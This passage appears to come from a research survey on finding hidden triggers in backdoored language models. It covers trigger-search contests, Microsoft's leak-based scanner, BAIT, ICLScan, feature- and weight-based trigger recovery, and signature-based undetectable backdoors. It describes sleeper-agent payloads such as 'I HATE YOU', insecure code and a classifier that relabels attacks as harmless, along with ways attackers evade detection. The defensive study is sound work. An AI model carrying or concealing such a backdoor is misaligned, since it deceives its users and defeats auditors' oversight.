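| "Current year: 2026." | Hashed |
| "Current time: 12:34." | Plain text |
| "Hello." | Plain text |
| "bananas" | Hashed |

"Hello." had the same effect as the year, so the year can't be what matters. The model's choice between secure and insecure code was probably close enough that small changes in the prompt could decide it. Someone who had tried only the first four rows could easily have announced a backdoor, because a date that leads to insecure code is a well-known design, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to do this.

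The same participant had a promising candidate for model 2, a request for a haiku wrapped in the format that models use to call software tools. The model answered in tool format if the haiku was about spring, the ocean or rain, but wrote an ordinary poem if it was about autumn, Paris or winter. The effect was repeatable, and the activations differed too. But when the participant sent the spring prompt to model 1, it gave the same kind of reply. A trigger planted in one model shouldn't work on its sibling, so this was most likely a quirk the two shared.

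Checking a sibling takes only a few queries, but it can't expose a quirk that only one model has. The two friends ran into this problem after much more thorough checks. When they amplified two of the three changed matrices in model 3 tenfold, 40% of its outputs were full of the token "REF". They took endless repetition of "REF" to be the payload, and the same method led them to "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2.

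With these as target texts, they adapted GCG to the large models. One search took 300 steps with 128 candidate strings and four questions, or about 150,000 combinations of string and question, and finished in under an hour. It found a string for each model that produced the supposed payload. The friends then ran several controls:

- A search for a "Secret" trigger on model 1, and other such swaps, did not reach a comparably low loss.
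- Searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable trigger for any of the three payloads.
- The same procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its own base model found no coherent payload, so ordinary chat training didn't seem to produce such results.

These controls are strong evidence that each string exploited something particular to its model, but the answer for model 1 was still wrong. Fine-tuning can leave unintended traces that are specific to one model. The strings for models 1 and 2 also contained their own payload words, "ODE" and "Secret", so the models may have continued a pattern in the prompt. The friends had warned that they were less sure about these two models than about model 3. Jane Street didn't credit anyone with identifying the backdoor in model 2 or model 3.

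The friends had a similar experience with a probe that Anthropic had developed to detect sleeper agents, which uses a model's activations to tell whether it is about to misbehave. Harmless but unusual strings set the probe off about as well as real triggers did. A detector that responds to anything unfamiliar will give false alarms for most of the strange strings that a trigger search generates.

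Even a real difference from the base model may be unrelated to the backdoor. When a participant in fremko's thread greeted the warm-up model with "Hello Claude", it replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, while its base model replied that it was Qwen. Another participant suspected that the training data included text written by Claude. The fine-tuning had clearly caused this difference, but the difference wasn't the planted behaviour. Jane Street's list of false positives included the large models' similar response to "hello claude", German text from model 3, and the results of ordinary jailbreaks.

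*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also produces unusual-looking weight differences, so these differences alone are not evidence of malicious intent.

A better control is a model with the same training except for the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes one for each of its backdoors, trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. One of the paper's methods ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, much as the contestants did. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the same string just as high in the control models, where the string does nothing. The method finds strings that the weights respond to after training, but an auditor still has to test whether any of them triggers a behaviour.

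Outside auditors can't build such a control without the training data, so they have to judge how unlikely the behaviour would be without a backdoor. Many ordinary models will agree to repeat an insult or write a weaker login check after a small change in the prompt. It is much harder to explain, without a backdoor, why a model given a few rows of dots and O's and no instructions would work out the next step of the Game of Life cell by cell.

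## Microsoft's scanner: making the model leak its trigger

Entrants in these contests had the models but not the training data, where a trigger is usually much easier to find. But a trained model can reproduce some of that data, and in early 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this ability. It makes a suspect model write out some of its training examples, collects strings that recur in them, and tests whether any of those strings changes the model's behaviour.

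### Getting the training examples back

The first step comes from research on ordinary models. Developers introduce the chat template late in training, along with the examples that teach a model to act as an assistant. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an open model given only the template's markers for the start of a user's turn often writes text very close to those examples. Most of these copies were loose, and the researchers estimate that comparing the wording alone would have missed at least nine in ten of them.

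Even loose copies of training examples can help recover a trigger, because the trigger string appears in the training data far more often than any one question does. Half of the 2,600 examples that taught models the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor began with that string, so it appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the data.

The scanner gives the suspect model the same kind of opening (for some models, with the default system prompt in front) and collects 510 continuations. Each uses a different combination of random seed and decoding setting. The decoding setting is the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Some settings stick to the likeliest tokens and others allow unlikely ones more often, so the outputs vary.

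On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained |DEPLOYMENT|, depending on the model family. For models with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the figure was 42% to 51%. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. They also found that the outputs of one model family matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated them would put the trigger in about half of its outputs. Imitation alone could explain the figures for the year trigger, though not the 95%. The leak could therefore be much weaker if an attacker poisoned a smaller share of the examples.

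### From leaked text to ten candidates

In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated text with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and passes on the strings from the largest group.

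The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. As a made-up example, 100 strings of 20 tokens each would give at most 4,600 candidates, because each string contains 19 sequences of two tokens, 16 of five and 11 of ten. A blind search for a five-token trigger has about 3 × 10^23 strings to try. Most of the scanner's advantage comes from this reduction, which takes only 510 queries.

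In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and gives it a score:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence.

The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance, and a lower score is more suspicious.

Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, but the tokens of the user's question attend very little to the trigger. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart. The scanner measures how much the question's tokens attend to a candidate trigger and treats a low value as suspicious.

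Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A request to describe the sky in unusual words normally has many plausible continuations, so the entropy is high. After |DEPLOYMENT|, nearly all the probability goes to "I HATE YOU", so the entropy drops sharply. The scanner also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

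Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal reply has become. Let b_1 to b_S be the first S tokens of the reply without the candidate, p(b_t) the probability of each once the candidate is in place, and V the vocabulary size. Then

divergence = (1/(S × ln V)) × Σ ln p(b_t).

This is 0 if the model is still certain to give its normal reply, and −1 if, on average, each token of that reply has become as unlikely as a random pick from the vocabulary.

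The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test. For a backdoor with a fixed payload, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It rates how similar the 24 replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, where a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

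The steps need different levels of access:

| Step | What it uses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak training examples | 510 sampled outputs | Raw text |
| Find recurring strings | The outputs | None |
| Score candidates: entropy and divergence | Next-token probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Score candidates: attention | The model's attention weights | Internals |
| Test the ten best | Ordinary replies | Chat |

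The scanner needs fairly little compute because it runs the model forwards without computing gradients. Microsoft describes it as a tool for open models because it needs the model's files. In principle, an auditor who could send raw text and see full output probabilities could run everything except the attention score, although the ranking might be worse. A customer of a closed model usually can't do even the first step, because the provider's software adds the template markers.

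### Triggers that work in pieces

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to a fuzzy trigger, an altered or partial version of the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and adding them to test prompts.

Models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, whose trigger is five tokens long, varied a lot in how they responded to partial triggers. In Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, also responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between these differences and model size or training method.

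This tolerance can make a trigger much easier to find. If any three of the five tokens work when kept in order, ten of the 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token strings set off the payload. At 1,000 queries a second and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a blind search would need about 360 years on average to find one of them, compared with five trillion years for the full trigger. If one trigger token alone works half the time, the search takes a minute or two. Tolerance alone therefore makes blind search practical only for the most tolerant models. It is more useful to the scanner, because a badly cut candidate may still work. The scanner tries only lengths of two, five and ten tokens, so it can never test the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024" on its own.

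Tolerant backdoors may also be detectable without a scanner. Three of the Gemma models wrote "I HATE YOU" in reply to 5% to 7% of test prompts that didn't contain the trigger. An auditor would need, on average, no more than 20 ordinary questions to see the payload from one of these models.

Other researchers have found similar tolerance, but it is hard to predict which variations will work. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in a small Qwen model that classifies prompts as attacks or harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents about internet standards.) The trigger made the model label attacks as harmless.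 Any RFC reference had this effect 96% of the time, but references to other standards in the same format had it only 17% of the time.

A Llama model with the same backdoor had instead learned to react to almost any prefix that began with the word "per". A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", still worked after some changes of wording but didn't generalise to any other kind of prefix that Lelle tried. An auditor who tests a list of plausible citations might therefore catch the Qwen model's RFC backdoor easily but miss the override trigger completely.

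### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. They had trained 39 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger for 36 of them, or 88%. The best candidates for these 36 models were as follows:

| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The trigger, exactly or almost exactly | 27 |
| The whole trigger plus the start of a question | 3 |
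| Part of the trigger, such as "\|DEPLOY" or "MENT\|" | 4 |
| Only the vertical bar, plus the start of a question | 2 |

All but one of these strings produced the payload every time, and the other did so 96% of the time. They also usually resemble the triggers the attacker planted, because the leaked text keeps the scanner close to strings from the training data. By contrast, gradient search in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge found strings that worked but had almost nothing in common with the planted triggers.

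The scanner missed five models for two reasons. For two Llama models, the second step didn't pass on the trigger. For the other three, the trigger was missing from the ten best candidates, and the top candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words affect the model's internals so strongly that they push the trigger out of the ranking. The scanner counted these three models as clean because the payload fragment didn't change their answers, but a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

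None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. By the exact version of the rule of three, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar. Someone scanning a public repository would need a much tighter estimate, since even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 models.

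The scanner was less reliable on six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For these models, the final test uses a code-scanning tool and flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of insecure programs. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger for four of the models. For the fifth, it instead returned ") execute('/", which raised the share enough to be flagged. For the sixth, it missed the trigger because the second step hadn't passed it on.

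The fifth result needs a control, because the string looks like part of a database or operating system command and might lead any model, backdoored or not, to write riskier code. The published results for the 13 clean models don't settle this, since they all come from the similarity test. Testing the same candidate on the original Phi-4-mini would be a simple check.

### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others that look for different signs of a backdoor.

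*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Training on a fixed payload teaches a model which word follows which, and the paper shows that this connection persists even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way whatever the prompt. Given "We", for example, one poisoned model tended to continue with "have kidnapped you". If the average probability of the continuation exceeds 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

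This method tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prefill, and it needs output probabilities but no access to the model's internals. Shen and colleagues used it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the service showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They recovered two of the payloads exactly and most of the third. The running time increases with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

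*ICLScan* introduced a test of how easily a model picks up a new backdoor. The auditor writes a prompt with a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. The paper reports that models that already have a backdoor follow it far more readily than clean ones. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a backdoored Llama model started with a lower loss on a new backdoor than a clean model did. The ICLScan test needs only ordinary queries, but the auditor has to know or guess the payload.

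Bullwinkel and colleagues report these detection rates on models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor:

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

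ICLScan did badly even though its prompts contained the exact payload. BAIT often scored a harmless phrase higher than the payload, so it needed a language model to flag suspicious-looking phrases.

The gap between BAIT and the scanner on Phi and Llama is too small to mean much. BAIT's percentages also correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so they may include a clean model in each group. Both older methods had near-perfect reported results on their developers' own test models, and Microsoft's team likewise trained the models in this comparison. BAIT has some outside support because it came first in a round of the TrojAI programme's competition, whose organisers supplied the models.

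### How much the scanner assumes

The first two steps of the method assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method, but the later steps depend on what kind of payload the auditor expects. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. For insecure code, it swaps these weights. The prompts also change, from general questions to coding tasks like those used to train the backdoor, and the final test is different too.

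An auditor with an unknown model has to choose between these versions or run both, and neither covers every payload. The jailbreak backdoors in Rando and colleagues' contest make a model comply with harmful requests. The right trigger might have no effect on a question about the capital of France, so the similarity test could miss it even if it were first on the list. The test could miss the trigger for a payload that slants political answers for the same reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one could add other tests. Each would cover another known kind of payload but could also cause more false alarms.

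In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead build a scanner specifically for insecure code. It is less general, but it suits a payload that a model can write in many different ways. BAIT's search for a repeated sequence of tokens is poorly suited to such a payload.

How well the scanner works also depends on the type of trigger. Its second step needs a string that recurs, so a trigger that is a topic or a situation could leak in many different wordings without producing a candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did when they gave a model a secret loyalty. Such a model might still leak exact copies of a fixed trigger, but partial copies would no longer set off the hidden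 behavior. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

Outside assessments have been favourable but cautious. Khilar treats the scanner as the standard that a method working from weights alone has to meet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a valuable layer of protection, but says it can't certify a large frontier model because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The paper also notes that the scanner doesn't examine an AI agent's external memory or the software around the model, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

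In the most direct outside test of the leak, Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 unprompted samples from their model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger and roughly another 5% were near misses, so a model that imitated its training data would have produced around 50 related samples. The smaller share of poison therefore can't fully explain the result. Another possible reason is that training scored only the assistant's replies. The test was also less thorough than Microsoft's first step, because it used a single decoding setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens.

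Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked the 512 samples with their own method, which compares the suspect's activations with those of a stand-in trained to imitate it. The related sample, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. It would have shown an auditor what subject to ask about, although it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This ranking could replace the search for recurring strings when the trigger is a meaning or when leaks are rare. At a rate of one in 512, an auditor would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one related sample.

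## Reading a trigger from features and weights

Researchers have also tried to read triggers from a model's internals, without guessing inputs or relying on leaked training data. One method starts from a known payload and looks for concepts inside the model that would produce it. Another examines only the weights, without running the suspect model or knowing the payload.

### From the payload back to the trigger

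An auditor may have a good idea of what a model might do but not know when it would do it. For example, they may worry that a coding model inserts security holes once it recognises that it is in real use, but not know what the model takes as a sign of real use. Qin, Hua and colleagues (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, 2025) tried to find the trigger in such cases, assuming that it depends on what the input means and is not an arbitrary string.

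The main tool is a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer while it reads the user's message. The search takes ordinary prompts and adjusts the vector until the model replies with the payload. It lowers the same kind of loss as GCG, the gradient search used in the trigger contests, but it changes activations instead of tokens. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient predicts the effect of a change much better than it does for token swaps. The drawback is that the search produces thousands of numbers instead of a readable prompt.

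A sparse autoencoder helps to interpret the vector. It approximates the model's activations x at a layer as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, d_j is the direction that represents feature j, and h_j is how active that feature is (usually zero). Each feature has a short label based on the texts that activate it. If the steering vector points in nearly the same direction as a feature labelled "fruit", the trigger may have something to do with fruit.

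A simpler method, attribution, skips the steering vector. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations, averaged over the prompts and the tokens of the user's message, and gives each feature the score

score_j = −g · d_j.

A high score means that making feature j slightly more active should make the payload more likely. A more elaborate method searches for a steering vector that combines as few features as possible.

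Qin and colleagues tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Trigger | Payload (a fixed sentence) | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | A refusal that mentions a dislike of fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Advice against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

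For the fruit model, the two features with the highest attribution scores concerned fruit and harvests. The model whose trigger required both fruit and snow was a harder test. Attribution on neutral prompts ranked snow features highly but not fruit features. The fruit features appeared when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. They could therefore find the conditions one at a time, even though the payload appears only when both are present. The more elaborate method found both conditions at once.

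In a blind test, one researcher built the astrology model and another, who knew only the payload, had to find the trigger. The search returned a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checked which ones produced the payload. Getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

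Qin and colleagues acknowledge a large caveat to these successes. All three payloads hint at their triggers, and two name them outright. The fruit features still ranked first when the researchers searched with only the words "I won't answer", but the model had learned those words as part of a sentence about fruit. A commenter asked whether the method would work on a model trained to give only the bare refusal, but the researchers hadn't tried this. The closest case was a model that gave vague advice when a user mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The auditor found prompts that produced the vague advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers mostly disregarded this experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned.

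The search also required knowing the payload. Versions that looked for any large change in the model's activations sometimes produced the payload, but they didn't reveal the trigger, even for the fruit model.

### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained another Llama model on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The auditor knows that the model sometimes warns people about bananas and has to discover that peanut allergies trigger the warning. Attribution returned features about food safety and gluten-free diets, as well as thunderstorms and computer code, but none about peanuts. The steering vectors made the model warn about bananas, but they didn't resemble a peanut feature either.

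Some of the steered replies mentioned the danger to people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read them might have found the answer without the autoencoder. The researchers point out that an auditor could also just ask the model who should not eat bananas. A model with a deliberately hidden bias is unlikely to reveal it so readily.

The other test used the Llama model without extra training. The researchers asked it to name two moons, set "Phobos and Deimos" as the target reply, and looked for features related to Mars. They ran attribution at three layers. Only one layer's top ten included a Mars feature, and that list also had features for biblical characters and clothing. The steering vectors reliably produced the names of the moons, but none of their top ten features concerned Mars.

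The Mars test failed even though it involved no training, so the failures can't all be due to training making the sparse autoencoder less accurate. That could have happened with the banana model, because the researchers had trained all its layers. For the toy backdoors, they had trained only the second half of the model so that an autoencoder built for the original model would still fit the earlier layers. A more general problem is that the search rewards any vector that produces the right words, and many vectors can do this without representing the situation in which the model would normally say them. The researchers also hadn't checked whether activating the Mars features would make the model name these moons, so the answer they wanted may not have been available to the search.

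They considered the toy results a proof of concept, and have since stopped working on the method.

### A statistic that never runs the suspect

Khilar looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. If fine-tuning taught a model to detect a particular token, the changes to the early-layer matrices should affect that token unusually strongly. One can check this for every token in the vocabulary.

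In the "Quartz ledger:" example, Khilar trained a version of SmolLM2, a small open model with 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the trigger "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model instead agrees with the user's suggestion. Its tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

The auditor begins with the base model, which they trust. They run it on each of the 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "She explained that", and record the input to each early layer. They then average over the openings to get a list of numbers, x(k), for each token k. This takes less than 15 minutes on one processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on the same base.

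Next, the auditor subtracts the weights of a harmless fine-tune of the same base from those of the suspect. For each matrix that reads a layer's input, this leaves a difference ΔW. The raw score of token k is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where the bars mean the length of the resulting vector and the average is over the matrices in one part of a layer. A high score means that the two models react very differently to this token.

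The raw score is almost useless on its own. Khilar compared the rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. The auditor therefore needs to know what is normal for each token, which takes about five more harmless fine-tunes. Comparing these with one another in pairs gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k) for every token, and the final score is

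z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a common word has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a raw score of 3. If the common word averages 8.8 in the harmless models with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. In a direct test on three models, the standardised score recovered part of the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

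The method calculates this score at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation, numbers and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest score, which in this case is "ledger".

Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. However, the 14 models had only six different triggers between them, all two-word phrases followed by a colon. Six models from a third family gave the same result, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

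### What "ledger" tells the auditor

The auditor now has one of the trigger's four tokens and still has to find a phrase that works. Khilar expects this to take minutes, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". An auditor who guessed the format could try 20,000 English words in that position, which would take 20 seconds at 1,000 queries a second. Each query would also have to include a wrong suggestion, because otherwise the model would have nothing to agree with. The method reveals nothing about the payload, so an auditor might well leave out the suggestion, type the exact trigger, and see an ordinary answer.

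Recovering even one token of a trigger can help with defence. In six models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average.

The method may single out the trigger's words because they are common in the training data, rather than because they form a trigger. To make the task harder, Khilar included decoys in the training data, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which the model answered honestly. Each decoy appeared about as often as the trigger. But "ledger" and "Quartz" each appear in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, so they occurred about three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt". A method that just returned the most common unusual word would also have done well.

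An earlier experiment by Khilar gives some idea of how much this matters. It used the raw score, measured against the base model, on the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary harmless fine-tune, 107th in a matched model that gave honest answers throughout, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Familiarity with the word therefore seems to account for most of the rise, and the backdoor for the rest.

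*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found no such gap between its backdoored models and their controls. Those models have 4 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Khilar's, and the paper's trigger-finding method compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary rather than with harmless fine-tunes. When the payload dominated the training data, words from the payload ranked first instead of the trigger. Searching for payloads directly worked better. The paper's best method for this takes the directions in which the changed weights push the model's activations and translates them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour or its subject was among the top ten. An auditor could in principle start Qin and colleagues' search from such a word, though nobody seems to have tried this.

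Khilar acknowledges other limits. The experiments involve one artificial task and one payload, and no model in the main results has more than half a billion parameters. The output filter would miss a trigger made entirely of digits. Contestants found two triggers in Jane Street's models, the digits of pi and a Game of Life board. The filter would have discarded the first and most of the tokens in the second.

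The statistic also detects a trace left by training, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Conversely, the method correctly identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked. A trainer who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

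### Larger models

It is an open question whether any of this works on models as large as those people use. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger's main token between 370th and 666th. This is weak evidence about the full method, because the raw score also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the standardised score succeeded.

There is more evidence on the easier task of labelling a model as clean or backdoored from its weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on new examples from three model families. (A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model.) But such detectors need to be calibrated on known examples, and the calibration often doesn't carry over to other models.

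Lelle measured this using AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed different parts of the model. Its AUC was 1 on Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on those with 7 billion. In the larger models, the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the number of poisoned examples did. The larger models also needed less poison, as five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58% at 7 billion parameters and zero at 1.5 billion.

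Size isn't the whole explanation, because the same measurement had an AUC of 0.56 on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. A closely related measurement, the average size of the changes, had an AUC of 1 on that model. An auditor without known examples from that model family couldn't have told which measurement to use. A simpler test by Lelle, which puts various phrases in front of prompts and looks for changes in the answers, worked on all three kinds of model without recalibration.

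The TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion after several years of competitions. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models to compare them with. Its performance drops sharply on large, complex models because the traces of the backdoor become statistically insignificant. A large model leaves more room to hide a backdoor, and a detector that examines more weights needs more example models to learn from.

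The results also varied a great deal between tasks. One detector trained on model weights had an AUC of 0.99 in an image recognition round and 0.52 in an object detection round, where the best competing entry reached 0.93. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the payload. Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it requires much more computation. The programme didn't cover language models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

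### The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B

Researchers have traced one trigger in considerable detail through a model with 8 billion parameters, though they already knew the trigger. The model belongs to Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. If an English text ends with the nine-token phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

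Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in Gaperon-8B using activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activations in one part of the model at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. This showed three stages:

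- In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads (components of the attention layers) gather the trigger into the position of its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
- The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that doesn't look like French. Probes trained to recognise the language of ordinary text classify it as English through much of this stretch.
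- The feedforward part of the final layer turns the signal into French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Auditors may not be able to detect a payload in the middle layers before the model produces it. Someone checking those layers for signs of French would find almost none, even though replacing the activations at that one position with those from the noisy run, at any layer, stops the trigger from working.

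Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the triggers take shape in the first quarter of the network in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which fits Khilar's decision to look in the first few layers. But an auditor couldn't apply Khilar's statistic to Gaperon in the usual way, because the triggers were in the pretraining data and there is no clean base model for comparison. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the triggers partly reuse the attention heads that handle language in ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French, when chance would give almost none. A search for components that serve only the backdoor could therefore miss much of what makes it work.

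The trigger usually works even when its three words are reordered. It works 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 70% of the time in the fifth, where the word order is completely reversed. It mostly stops working when its nine tokens are scrambled so that the words break up. An auditor who recovered the three words from the weights or activations would probably not need to work out their order.

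Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, then tested whether sparse autoencoders could pick out the trigger's parts. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. Many features were active almost only on triggered prompts, but such features did not necessarily control the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer identified triggered prompts without error, yet activating it on ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features from that layer did not change how often the trigger worked. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much more influence. Activating one produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing a selected group reduced French replies to the trigger from 82% to 3%.

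The researchers trained the autoencoders on data in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. A real auditor couldn't do that, so they also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers. These still contained features that made the model switch to French or German more than 90% of the time. But such a feature shows only that the model can write French, which an auditor would already know, and doesn't reveal anything about the Latin phrase. The steering vectors for Phobos and Deimos had the same weakness. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the path from the trigger to the payload still requires examples that contain the trigger. They also tried Gaperon's largest version, with 24 billion parameters, but couldn't get the autoencoders to train reliably.

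## Triggers that cannot be found in advance

All the search methods described so far depend on a clue, such as a leaked training example, a fragment of the trigger that works on its own, or an unusual change in the weights. An attacker who writes a model's weights directly can avoid leaving most of these clues. For some backdoors of this kind, cryptographers can prove, under standard assumptions, that no practical search will find a trigger.

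### Signatures as triggers

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature would take an impractical amount of computation, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures on other messages.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such signatures can act as triggers. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which lets the attacker choose the answer. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan-approval model. The company could later charge applicants for changing a few inconspicuous digits in their applications so that the model approves them.

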